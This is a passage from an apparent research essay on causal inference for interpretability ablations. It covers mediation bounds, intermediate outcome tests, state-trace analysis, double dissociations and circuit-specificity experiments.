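If the model needs both variables, restoring $M$ alone has no effect, and a researcher who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that the model was in world B. If either variable is enough, a researcher who only broke $M$ would make the same mistake. The second case may be fairly common, given how often self-repair occurs. The definitions above therefore include two indirect effects, $\delta(0)$ and $\delta(1)$, and it is worth measuring both.

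### Randomising the treatment doesn't reveal the path

Social scientists have the same problem with people. For example, they can randomly assign some participants to read a news story, then measure anxiety as a possible mediator and opinion on immigration as the outcome. Because the assignment is random, both measured effects are sound. But the indirect effect also depends on $Y(1, M(0))$, the opinion someone would hold if they had read the story but felt only as anxious as they would have without it. Ordinary experiments don't create that condition.

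Imai and colleagues therefore worked out which average indirect effects are consistent with the data from such an experiment. Suppose $M$ and $Y$ are both either 0 or 1. Let $P_1$ stand for a share of the people who received the treatment and $P_0$ for a share of those who didn't, so that $P_1(Y{=}0)$ is the share of treated people with $Y = 0$. Then the average indirect effect $\bar\delta(1)$ must lie between these limits:

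$$\text{Lower:}\quad -\min\big\{P_1(Y{=}0),\;\; P_0(M{=}1) + P_1(Y{=}0, M{=}1),\;\; P_0(M{=}0) + P_1(Y{=}0, M{=}0)\big\}$$
$$\text{Upper:}\quad \min\big\{P_1(Y{=}1),\;\; P_0(M{=}1) + P_1(Y{=}1, M{=}1),\;\; P_0(M{=}0) + P_1(Y{=}1, M{=}0)\big\}$$

A share can't be negative, so the range from the lower limit to the upper limit always includes zero, whatever the data look like and however many people take part. The limits for $\bar\delta(0)$ have the same form.

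In the 100-prompt example, $P_0(M{=}1)$ is 1, while $P_1(Y{=}1, M{=}1)$ and $P_1(Y{=}0, M{=}0)$ are both 0.5. The limits are therefore −0.5 and 0, the indirect effects in worlds A and B.

Researchers often respond with a second experiment. After showing that the treatment changes $M$, they change $M$ directly and show that this changes $Y$. Imai and colleagues explain that this "causal chain" approach generally fails because the two effects may occur in different people. The same can happen with prompts. Suppose the ablation removes the attention pattern on 60 of 100 prompts. The researcher then breaks the pattern directly on all 100, and the model loses the right answer only on the other 40. Multiplying the two average effects suggests an indirect effect of 24 percentage points. The true indirect effect is zero, because the ablation never removes the pattern on a prompt where the answer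 depends on it. With other numbers, the indirect effect can even have the opposite sign to the one the two averages suggest.

Changing the mediator directly still gives some information about the indirect effect. Imai and colleagues simulated a population based on a real experiment about immigration news and anxiety, in which the true indirect effect was 0.301. When they randomised only the treatment, the data were consistent with any effect from −0.175 to 0.825. Adding a second group, in which both the treatment and the mediator were randomised, narrowed the range to 0.090 to 0.693. This range shows that the effect is positive but leaves its size very uncertain.

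### Intermediate outcome tests

Researchers in other fields often conclude that one change causes another because the same intervention produced both, without running the extra experiment. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (Blackwell, Ma and Opacic, 2024) reviews 487 empirical papers from three leading political science journals. Of these, 161 included at least one quantitative test of a mechanism, but only 16 of those used formal mediation analysis. Roughly 40% used an intermediate outcome test, in which researchers estimate the treatment's effect on a possible mediator and treat that effect as evidence about the mechanism.

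The joint-drop inference has the same form: ablation (the treatment) lowered both accuracy (the outcome) and the explanation score (the mediator), so the fall in the explanation score must be part of why accuracy fell.

Researchers interpret these tests in two ways. Some take an effect on $M$ as evidence that $M$ is part of the mechanism, which Blackwell and colleagues call the establishment interpretation. Others make the more modest claim that $M$ can't be part of the mechanism if the treatment doesn't affect it. This is the falsification interpretation. Blackwell and colleagues show that randomising the treatment doesn't justify either interpretation.

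The data can't establish that there is an indirect effect, because they always allow it to be zero. In one of their examples, students in Santiago took a one-hour tour of a museum about the victims of Pinochet's dictatorship. The tour increased the share of students reporting strong negative emotions by 46 percentage points and support for democratic institutions by 15 points. The original researchers reasonably suggested that the emotional experience was an important part of the mechanism, but the indirect effect through negative emotions could have been anywhere from −0.22 to 0.80.

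The failure of falsification is more surprising. Effects on individual prompts can cancel out, leaving an average effect of zero. Suppose an ablation removes the induction pattern on 20 out of 100 prompts, all of which need it. On another 20, it introduces the pattern, and the model copies a word when it should have done something else. The average of $M$ hasn't changed, but the changes in $M$ on individual prompts have lowered accuracy by 40 points.

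Blackwell and colleagues show that the falsification interpretation holds if the treatment can only ever move $M$ in one direction (monotonicity). Individual effects then can't cancel out, so if the average effect on $M$ is zero, the treatment doesn't change anyone's $M$, and the indirect effect must also be zero. More generally, the indirect effect can't be larger than the average effect on $M$. If an ablation only ever weakens the pattern, and does so on 3% of prompts, then at most 3 percentage points of the change in accuracy can pass through the pattern.

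A few exceptions to this assumption are enough to weaken the conclusion. If the treatment might move up to 5% of people in the wrong direction, a zero average effect on $M$ is still compatible with an indirect effect of up to 10 points. In an experiment on reducing prejudice, Blackwell and colleagues used machine learning to look for groups of participants in whom the treatment seemed to lower the proposed mediators. They found such groups for all four mediators, so monotonicity appears to fail there. Self-repair is some reason to doubt monotonicity in networks too, since an ablation that weakens the pattern in one head may strengthen it in a backup head.

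Even where monotonicity holds, it doesn't establish an indirect effect. Blackwell and colleagues also assume that $M$ improves $Y$ on average, but an indirect effect of zero remains possible because $M$ might not affect $Y$ for the particular people whose $M$ the treatment changed. If each effect runs in a single direction for every individual, the data can sometimes establish an indirect effect. The data couldn't do so in the 100-prompt example, because world B satisfies all of these conditions.

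These tests may still be useful as a source of clues for further experiments. Green, Ha and Bullock, whom Blackwell and colleagues quote, had earlier proposed measuring many possible mediators and starting to set aside those that the treatment doesn't affect. They acknowledged that this assumes the treatment affects everyone similarly, and they offered it only as a way to find such clues. A joint drop could similarly help researchers choose which variables to restore.

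Blackwell and colleagues use the term "assumption smuggling" for presenting a conclusion without disclosing the strong assumptions it needs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) makes a similar criticism of interpretability papers, arguing that they report scores such as faithfulness or ablation effects as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would connect the two. Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a section setting out those assumptions, although six discussed them in part. They also report finding no such section in a larger set of 30 papers, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could easily have missed one. The audit of ten papers is better evidence, though Lin and Liu picked those papers by hand.

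### Why networks are easier than people

No ordinary experiment on people can measure $Y(1, M(0))$, but a researcher can measure it in a network with one extra run. The researcher records $M$ in the intact model, ablates the component, and runs the same prompt again with $M$ set to its recorded value.

The closest equivalent with people is what Imai and colleagues call the crossover design. Each participant goes through both conditions, and in the second one researchers hold the mediator at the value it had in the first. This identifies the average indirect effect if the first session doesn't affect the second, and if forcing the mediator to a value has the same effect as that value arising naturally. The first assumption is often doubtful with people, because a news story they read in the first session can still influence them in the second. It holds for a network, because running a prompt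 doesn't change the weights.

McGrath and colleagues describe causal analysis of networks as almost the opposite of causal analysis elsewhere. In a network, researchers know the whole causal model down to the individual parameters, can run long chains of interventions quickly, and can read every variable at once.

This also removes the need to assume monotonicity. Social scientists can't observe the same person's mediator with and without the treatment at the same moment, so they can't count the people whose mediator the treatment moved in the wrong direction. With a network, a researcher can compare $M$ on each prompt before and after the ablation. If $M$ didn't change on a prompt, by definition none of the ablation's effect on that prompt passed through $M$.

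Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, ran a test of this kind. Their model, AION-1, predicts a galaxy's redshift (a stand-in for its distance) from brightness measurements and an image. They found that Head 3 mattered far more than any other head in the first layer. Among the dustiest fifth of galaxies, zeroing it reduced the model's share of redshift variance explained from 0.863 to 0.754.

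Four heads in later layers also affected predictions for these galaxies, although much less. To test whether Head 3 acted by passing information to them, the researchers ablated it again while holding all four heads at their outputs from the intact run. This removed only 3% of the damage, about the same as holding four unrelated heads fixed. So almost none of the effect of ablating Head 3 passed through the later heads, even though ablating each of them also affected predictions.

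The result rules out these four heads as the main route, but the effect might still pass through MLP blocks, through many weak connections to other heads, or directly along the residual stream. Zhang and colleagues also tested four kinds of explanation for what Head 3 computes and found support for none.

The requirement that forcing $M$ has no side effects is still hard to meet in networks. When a researcher restores $M$ in an ablated model, $M$ comes from the intact run and most other activations come from the damaged one. Later layers may never have processed such a combination. If accuracy then stays at 50%, the reason may be that world B is the true one, or that the unusual combination disrupted the later layers, much as a badly chosen replacement value can distort an ordinary ablation.

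Restoring too much is just as misleading. If the researcher restores the whole residual stream after the ablated layer, accuracy always returns to 100%, because this undoes the ablation. The test is informative only if the restored variable contains what the explanation describes and little else.

### When there is no M to set

All of this requires an $M$ that the network computes somewhere a researcher can overwrite it. A head's output and an attention pattern on a particular prompt both qualify. Many interpretability metrics don't, because researchers calculate them from outputs or from averages over many inputs.

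The prefix-matching score is a borderline case. Researchers calculate it on random tokens but usually measure accuracy on ordinary prompts. There is no prefix-matching score inside the model when it answers a question about the capital of Egypt. A researcher can restore the head's attention weights on that question, but this tests a claim about the weights, which may behave differently from the score.

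A probe's accuracy is further removed from the model, because no part of the model uses the probe's output. Researchers can restore the activations that the probe takes as input, but those activations also carry other information, and many different activations would produce the same output.

Zhang and colleagues' results show that a probe's score can fall with little change in the model's performance. They trained a probe to predict how spread out a galaxy looks from the outputs of all twelve heads in AION-1's first layer, and it explained 0.891 of the variance. A new probe trained without Head 1, the most predictive single head, explained only 0.771. But zeroing Head 1 barely changed the model's redshift predictions. The model does use how spread out a galaxy looks, because the variance explained in redshift fell from 0.931 to 0.556 when the researchers replaced each image with a compact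 blob. It evidently got enough of that information from the other heads, so the stable predictions after zeroing Head 1 didn't show that the property was irrelevant.

Other metrics leave even less to restore. A circuit's sufficiency score summarises what the model does under other interventions and isn't a step in the model's computation. A score for a feature's written label depends on the label's wording, and the result of a test with human readers depends on the readers. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether an ablation lowered accuracy "through" one of these scores. The researcher has to name an internal variable that the score is supposed to track, and test that variable instead.

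### What a joint drop still rules out

Even without a restoring run, a joint drop rules out the hypotheses that the component has no influence on $M$ or none on $Y$, at least for the ablation method and prompts used. If $M$ had stayed the same on every prompt, the researcher could have ruled it out as a mediator. Because $M$ fell, it remains a possible one.

Results for individual prompts can rule out more. The strongest version of claim 3 is that the ablation affects performance only through $M$. *Testing Mechanisms* (Kwon and Roth, 2026) calls this kind of hypothesis the sharp null of full mediation, and economists have a test for it. If the hypothesis is true, the treatment can't change the outcome for anyone whose mediator it leaves unchanged.

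Kwon and Roth's main example is an experiment in Saudi Arabia, where most men underestimated how many other men accepted women working outside the home. Men who were given accurate information about this were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-search service, and in the following months their wives were more likely to apply for jobs. The information also increased the number of women who applied for jobs without being signed up, which shouldn't have happened if the service were the whole explanation. Assuming that the information never stopped a man from signing his wife up, Kwon and Roth estimate that it affected job applications for at least 11% of the women whose husbands wouldn't have used the service with or without the information.

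Kwon and Roth need that assumption and careful statistics because they can't see the same couple in both conditions. With a network, the researcher only has to look for prompts where the answer changed and $M$ didn't, and one clear case refutes full mediation. The number of prompts on which $M$ changed also limits the size of the indirect effect. If accuracy fell by 50 points but $M$ changed on only 10 prompts out of 100, at least 40 points of the loss can't have come through $M$.

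In the 100-prompt example, the two falls coincide exactly, so this check doesn't rule out full mediation, and the limit is the full 50 points. This modestly supports world A, though it doesn't rule out world B. Average scores alone don't provide even this much support. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% and an explanation score falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the model may have lost the right answer on different prompts from those on which the explanation stopped fitting.

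## Could general damage to the model explain both falls?

In world B, the ablation broke the attention pattern and the answer through two different components. More simply, an ablation can make the whole model worse, which lowers both scores because both depend on how well the model works overall.

### One factor behind both scores

Let $g$ stand for the model's overall capability, and suppose that each score rises with it:

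$$\text{accuracy} = f(g), \qquad \text{explanation score} = h(g), \qquad f \text{ and } h \text{ increasing}$$

Any ablation that lowers $g$ then lowers both scores, whichever component it removes and whatever the explanation is about. For example, an ablation in an early layer might add enough noise to the residual stream to make every later layer slightly less reliable. The model would get more questions wrong, and its induction heads would attend to the right token less often. Both scores would fall, but that wouldn't show that the ablated component had any special role in induction.

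One joint drop can't rule out general damage. It gives only two points, (0.90, 0.80) for the intact model and (0.70, 0.60) for the ablated one, and some rising curve always passes through two such points. Huang's comparison with random heads shows that ablating this head does an unusual amount of damage, but the damage could still be general.

Restoring $M$ would help here too, but many interpretability metrics have no internal variable to restore. Researchers using those metrics have to compare the ablation with other ablations and the task with other tasks.

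### Why a scatter plot has the same problem

Suppose a researcher ablates each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in turn and finds a correlation of 0.8 between a head's effect on accuracy and its effect on the explanation score. General damage could still explain this correlation, because heads differ in how much they write to the residual stream, and removing a larger output disturbs every later layer more.

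Let $s_i$ be the size of the disturbance from ablating head $i$, and suppose the two losses are

$$\text{accuracy loss}_i = a\,s_i + u_i, \qquad \text{explanation loss}_i = b\,s_i + v_i$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are unrelated to each other and to $s_i$. If size accounts for 80% of the variance in each loss, the two losses have a correlation of 0.8, even though nothing else connects them. Adding more heads only makes the estimate of this correlation more precise.

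The size of a disturbance to a model can predict the damage very closely. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks (an alternative to attention that processes its input in sequence). When they added meaningless disturbances of different sizes at the smallest model's six attention blocks, accuracy fell almost exactly in proportion to the size of the disturbance (r = 1.00). When they ablated the same blocks instead, the correlation was 0.97.

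Dividing each loss by the size of the disturbance wouldn't fully solve the problem, because location also matters. Disturbances of about 0.19 times the size of the residual stream lowered accuracy by 0.58 percentage points at one block and 0.08 at another. A sensitive location could make both scores fall further, just as a large output could.

The same explanation applies when researchers compare models instead of ablations, because more capable models tend to score higher on many measures.

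### What neuropsychologists learned from brain lesions

Neuropsychologists have argued for decades over whether losing two abilities after a brain injury shows that the abilities share a mechanism. Damasceno (2010) writes in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* that a local lesion produces a syndrome, not an isolated symptom. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023) add in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* that damage to one part of a complex system can disrupt a function that is not located in that part. One injury may also cause two deficits by damaging neighbouring regions that do different jobs.

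Even when deficits in two abilities are strongly correlated, damage can impair one much more than the other. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* discusses 30 patients with damage to the left arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that connects language areas. Their scores for naming pictures and repeating words had a correlation of 0.73. But one patient named 95% of the pictures and repeated only 60% of the words, while another named 28% of the pictures and repeated every word correctly.

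Neuropsychologists therefore pay particular attention to dissociations. In a **single dissociation**, a patient does much better on one task than on another. This pattern is more informative than two deficits together, because damage that affected all abilities equally wouldn't produce it.

But tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose two tasks use the same resource, and one needs 80% of the normal supply while the other needs 30%. A brain injury that leaves half the supply will eliminate the first ability and spare the second, even though no part of the brain specialises in either. The same could happen in a language model if an ablation left it just capable enough to answer easy questions.

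A **double dissociation** adds a second patient with the opposite pattern. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives a well-known example from reading. Patient KT could read all regular and invented words, but only 47% of irregular words, which break the usual rules of pronunciation. Patient WB could read 90% of real words but couldn't read even the simplest invented ones. If invented words were simply harder, KT should have had trouble with them too. A traditional explanation is that people have one system for applying pronunciation rules and another for recognising whole words.

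Some apparent double dissociations still fit a single resource. Consider two imaginary patients:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 90% | 70% |
| Patient B | 20% | 50% |

Suppose patient A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B does the reverse. If A also outperforms B on both tasks, B may just have a more severe version of the same injury. This only requires performance on task 1 to fall more steeply than performance on task 2 as a shared resource runs out. Bullinaria discusses such patterns as resource artefacts. To avoid them, researchers should compare the patients on each task and look for one who does better than the other on task 1 but worse on task 2.

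### State-trace analysis

State-trace analysis extends this comparison to any number of conditions. Researchers plot one score against the other, with one point per condition, and check whether a single curve that always rises (or always falls) could pass through all the points.

Titz (2025), in *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement*, derives the test from the chain rule. In the notation used here, if accuracy and the explanation score both depend only on $g$, then

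$$\frac{d\,(\text{explanation score})}{d\,(\text{accuracy})} = \frac{h'(g)}{f'(g)} \geq 0$$

wherever accuracy responds to $g$. The curve can bend as much as it likes, but it can't turn downwards.

Suppose the researcher from the opening example tries four ablations:

| Ablation | Accuracy | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Q | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| R | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| S | 0.65 | 0.75 |

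P, Q, R and the intact model at (0.90, 0.80) fit one factor, but S does not. Its accuracy lies between those of Q and R, so for any $f$ and $h$ that rise with $g$, its $g$ must also lie between theirs, and its explanation score should be between 0.50 and 0.60. The score is 0.75, so at least one other factor must be involved, such as a part of the model that affects accuracy without affecting what the explanation score measures.

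Two scores can easily stay highly correlated even when a single factor can't explain both. In an example with six points, Titz moves one point far enough to rule out a single factor, but the correlation drops only from 0.96 to 0.89.

Real scores are also noisy. With 200 test questions, the difference in accuracy between Q and S could easily be due to chance. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* (Langsford, Stephens and colleagues, 2019) uses a statistical test that finds the best-fitting rising curve and checks whether the data depart from it more than chance would explain. In the paper's simulations, the test tended to detect two factors when the correlation between them was below 0.9, and often missed them when it was higher. A factor that nearly always moves with general capability would therefore be hard to detect.

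Some published dissociations fail this test. In *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, Jarvis, Keage and colleagues (2023) reanalysed an influential study of how people judge what others think and feel. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex and people with psychopathy did worse than healthy people at judging feelings, but not at judging thoughts. But the average scores of the study's five groups didn't depart significantly from a single rising curve. When Jarvis and colleagues tested 114 older adults in more detail, they found clear departures. Five points may have been too few to reveal one, so the reanalysis weakens the original evidence but doesn't show that there is only one factor.

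#### What the test assumes

The argument depends on both scores being monotonic in the hidden factor $g$, which here means that neither score falls as $g$ rises. Kadlec and van Rooij point out in *Beyond Existence* that if only one score is monotonic, a single factor can produce any pattern.

Accuracy probably satisfies this assumption in most cases, but an interpretability score might not. Suppose the score measures how well human readers predict the model's answers with the help of an explanation. Moderate damage could make the answers erratic and lower the score. Severe damage could make the model give the same answer to every question, and the score would rise again because anyone could predict that answer. A researcher would then see a broken curve even if general damage were the only cause.

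Flat stretches, where a score stays the same although what it measures has changed, are less of a problem. In *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026) compare a measure to a barometer whose needle sometimes sticks. A double dissociation requires only that the needle never systematically moves the wrong way. A single dissociation needs a much better barometer, because the researcher has to treat an unchanged score as evidence that nothing changed. The same problem arises when accuracy is near 100%.

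A broken curve can also appear when the underlying processes aren't independent. Kadlec and van Rooij give an example in which performance on one task is the sum of two processes, $p_1 + p_2$, and the second depends entirely on the first, with $p_2 = -p_1^2$. As $p_1$ increases, performance rises until $p_1 = 0.5$ and then falls. If performance on another task improves steadily with $p_1$, plotting the two tasks against each other gives a broken curve. Self-repair could have a similar effect in a network if one component did more as another did less.

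A single rising curve doesn't prove that there is only one factor, either. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings*, a study of face recognition, describes how several hidden variables can produce such a curve.

Suppose accuracy depends entirely on $M$, the variable that the explanation is about, and the explanation score measures $M$ well. On a plot of accuracy against the explanation score for one task, all the ablations would then lie on a single rising curve, just as they would with general damage. Points that don't lie on such a curve would count against both hypotheses. The plot can therefore show that general damage isn't the only cause of the falls, but it can't show that the explanation is right.

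Testing the model on other tasks is more useful here. If a head specialises in copying, ablating it should hurt copying more than arithmetic, and ablating some other component should do the opposite. We would have no reason to expect this pattern if the ablations only caused general damage.

### What does a double dissociation prove?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a double dissociation shows that a system has separate modules. Artificial neural networks became important in this debate because researchers could damage a network whose structure they already knew.

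*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to the parts of an even simpler system, a small electrical one, and argues that double dissociations typically won't reveal a system's modules even when it has them. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism. It attributes them to the tails of a bell curve of network performance, so a researcher who looks at enough damaged networks should expect to find some.

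That objection has some force in ablation research, because a researcher can test thousands of components and choose the two with the most opposite effects. Repeating the measurements on new prompts guards against noise in the scores, but it doesn't rule out that the two components are just the extremes of a continuous range.

The best-known network example is a 1995 study by Plaut. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, Plaut trained a network to connect written words with their meanings, and gave concrete words more semantic features than abstract words. Concrete words therefore relied more on the network's recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network, and less on its feed-forward connections. Damaging the feed-forward connections hurt performance on abstract words more, and damaging the recurrent connections hurt performance on concrete words more. The network had no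 separate modules for the two kinds of word, although by the usual reasoning these results would suggest that it did.

Bullinaria is less sceptical. He and Chater had concluded that damage to a fully distributed network can produce only single dissociations, provided the network is large enough that individual neurons don't act as modules. He thinks Plaut's result is compatible with this and that the disagreement is mostly about terminology. The two sets of connections did different jobs, even if neither job was specific to abstract or concrete words. But he also describes an exception in which global damage to a distributed network can produce a double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones, because frequency and regularity both protect a word from damage.

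Chater came to believe that double dissociation isn't a generally reliable way to reveal cognitive structure, and that each case needs to be judged alongside other evidence. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) likewise treats double dissociations as possible in distributed systems without separable modules.

The sceptics have a good case against inferring modules, but ruling out general damage requires only a weaker conclusion, for which the logic is sounder. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves that two measures can't depend on the same single source if they move in opposite directions between two conditions, assuming both are monotonic. None of the networks above is a counterexample. Plaut's network had at least two things that damage could affect separately, whether or not they count as modules.

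If ablating one head hurts copying more than arithmetic, and ablating another hurts arithmetic more than copying, the researcher should also check that the first ablation hurts copying more than the second does, and arithmetic less. If it does, and the differences are larger than noise, a single factor $g$ can't explain the results. The researcher would still need other evidence to show that either head performs the computation an explanation attributes to it.

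### Circuits that damage every task

Circuit research offers a large test of whether important components matter to one task in particular. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani compared the circuits for six tasks in five models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The tasks were:

- adding two-digit numbers (Addition)
- working out whether a logical expression is true or false (Boolean Logic)
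- the "Mary and John" task, known as indirect object identification (IOI)
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage
- answering science questions from the ARC benchmark, with its easy and hard sets counting as separate tasks

For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani estimated how much each component contributed to the right answer and kept the top 10%. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the examples. They did this with two estimation methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and at two levels of detail. At the component level, the candidates were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and each model had between 234 and 1,188 of them. At the neuron level, the candidates were individual MLP neurons, and each model had at least 229,376 of them.

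#### Necessity with a matched control

Next, Li and Subramani zero-ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Their necessity score includes a control for the damage that removing any set of components would do:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{control ablated}) - \text{acc}(\text{circuit ablated})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact model})}$$

The control is a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same number of each type as the circuit. If accuracy is 0.90 in the intact model, 0.75 with the control set ablated and 0.30 with the circuit ablated, necessity is 0.50. The formula from the first section, which has no control, gives 0.67.

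To measure specificity, they compared the damage from a task's own circuit with the damage from the other tasks' circuits. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. With six tasks, the specificity gap is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

This gap is a good test of the one-factor explanation. Suppose ablating circuit $B$ damages task $A$ by $t_A + d_B$, where $t_A$ is how fragile the task is and $d_B$ is how much general damage the ablation does. The task's fragility cancels out of the gap, leaving $d_A$ minus the average $d$ of the other five circuits. These differences average to exactly zero over all six tasks. Real accuracy scores have floors and ceilings, so general damage should produce an average gap close to zero rather than exactly zero, even if some tasks are much more fragile than others.

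The results were very different at the two levels:

| Circuit | Average necessity | Average specificity gap (points) | Median reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 | 88.6% |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 | 4.5% |

Reuse is the average share of an individual example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. It measures whether the model seems to use the same parts each time it does the task.

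For the component-level circuits found with EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit was almost as damaging as ablating the task's own, which is what general damage predicts. This was true even though the circuits did well enough on necessity and reuse that, by the usual standards, a researcher might say these components are how the model does the task. The gap between the two ablations was somewhat larger for RelP because of the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1.

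The make-up of the circuits probably explains much of this. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks, and the EAP-IG circuit for Addition contained 24 of them and nothing else. In Llama-3.2-3B, the Addition circuit included all 28 MLP blocks. A model that lost nearly all of its MLP blocks would probably be able to do very little.

This also casts some doubt on the necessity scores. Removing 24 of 26 MLP blocks leaves only two for the control set, so a fully matched control is impossible. Ablating a control with fewer MLP blocks would probably do less damage, which would make the circuit look more necessary. The specificity gap doesn't have this problem because it compares circuits with each other rather than with the control.

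The neuron-level gaps are far too large for the simple version of general damage to explain. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating a task's own neurons removed all of the model's accuracy on Addition and 55–72% of its accuracy on the three question-answering tasks. Ablating another task's neurons removed only 26–31% on these four tasks. But these circuits contained just a small part of what the model used on each example. They identify neurons that matter more for one task than for others, but are far from a full account of how the model does the task.

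Using zero as the replacement value doesn't seem to explain the contrast. With mean ablation, the gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points at the component level, and 36.1 and 30.7 points at the neuron level. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani also tested features, which had similar specificity to neurons and only slightly higher reuse.

#### Two exceptions

Li and Subramani took the components that appeared in a task's circuit for every example, then separated those that two tasks shared from those that only one task used. For most tasks, ablating the components unique to that task hurt other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception at the component level, as ablating its unique components removed 95% of accuracy on Addition and only 25% on the other tasks.

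The larger fall on Addition might reflect real specialisation, but task difficulty could explain part of it. A model has to produce an exact number to solve an addition problem, but it can score some points on the multiple-choice and true-or-false tasks by guessing. A stronger case for specialisation would also need the opposite result, an ablation that hurts another task and largely spares Addition.

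IOI was the exception at the neuron level, because ablating its circuit left accuracy unchanged. An experiment with features in Gemma-2-2B suggests why. Ablating the 256 features that IOI examples had in common also left accuracy at 100%. But when Li and Subramani ablated the top 10% of features for each example separately, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats. They concluded that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. A circuit built from what the examples have in common can therefore miss the components that select the name.

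#### Is shared machinery a problem?

Li and Subramani reply to their own criticism by suggesting that models may develop general-purpose operations and use them for many tasks, which could partly explain why models generalise so well. If so, the shared components are a real part of how the model does each task, and researchers should study them for their own sake.

There is some evidence for this in Llama-3.2-3B. All six of its EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head mostly attended to the start of the text, and the other two attended to the relevant tokens whatever the task. Li and Subramani call this preliminary and didn't analyse what the MLP blocks do.

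The reply seems right that a component every task needs is relevant to all of them, and a low specificity gap doesn't refute claim 1 (that the component affects performance). But a low gap does weaken the case for an explanation of one task in particular. If a paper says that certain components do addition, and removing them lowers accuracy on science questions just as much, then the fall in addition accuracy is poor evidence for that description. Finding the same components in the circuits for two tasks doesn't settle the matter either, since the tasks might share an algorithm or might just both need components that almost every task needs.

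### Disturbances of the same size in the same place

Li and Subramani's control removes different components, which may have smaller outputs or be in less sensitive parts of the model. Kousar and Zia used a control that keeps size and location the same.

When a researcher mean-ablates a block, the residual stream changes by $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$, where $x$ is the block's normal output and $\bar{x}$ is its average. Kousar and Zia instead added the same numbers in a shuffled order. The disturbance had the same overall size and entered at the same point, but it no longer had any relation to what the block had computed. They then measured

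$$\text{content effect} = \text{accuracy with shuffled disturbance} - \text{accuracy with real ablation}$$

A positive value means that losing the block's actual output does more harm than a meaningless disturbance of the same size.

The smallest of the three MambaVision models tested on 50,000 images had 12 blocks to ablate. Ablating L2B4 lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, more than ablating any other block, which made it the most important block by the usual standard. But the shuffled disturbances lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average. So the fall from ablating L2B4 is not evidence that what this block computes is especially important.

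The other blocks showed a similar pattern. Only one had a significantly positive content effect, of 0.19 points. The average effect across all 12 blocks was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016.

Shuffling could also mislead, because it can put large values in channels that are normally small. In the first layer of another image model, DeiT-Small, the shuffled disturbances lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. This looks like an extreme case of spoofing. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control that kept every value in place but randomly flipped the signs. In the smallest MambaVision model, this control gave nearly the same average content effect as shuffling, −0.005 points.

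The method can detect content effects when they exist. In DeiT-Small, the real ablation was worse than the shuffled disturbance by up to 4.2 points, and in Swin-T, a third image model, by up to 1.0 point. But these models also lost much more accuracy from a typical ablation than MambaVision did. Relative to the damage, content effects in the smallest MambaVision model (0.20) were about as large as in Swin-T (0.24) and much smaller than in DeiT-Small (0.91). So MambaVision mostly stands out for how little accuracy it loses when any one block is ablated, not for a lack of content effects.

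Kousar and Zia got a different result when they removed several blocks together. The smallest model lost 20.6 points when they ablated all six of its attention blocks, about seven times the sum of the losses from ablating each block alone. It lost 7.8 points when they applied shuffled disturbances to the same six blocks, even with the same shuffle throughout each stage of the network so that the disturbances could add up as they do in a real ablation. The model clearly depends on what these blocks compute, but ablating them one at a time barely showed this.

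## Can the scores fall together because of how they are calculated?

Both scores may fall because of how researchers calculate them, even when general damage isn't the cause. An explanation score often includes the model's task performance in its formula or depends on the same answers that determine accuracy. This dependence, called metric coupling, can make the two scores move together whatever the ablated component does.

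### When the formulas share a term

Circuit faithfulness is a simple example. Barez and colleagues' sufficiency score divides the circuit's performance by the full model's, so the capability score is one of its two terms. Other versions subtract a baseline first, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) do in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods:

$$F = \frac{C - A}{B - A}$$

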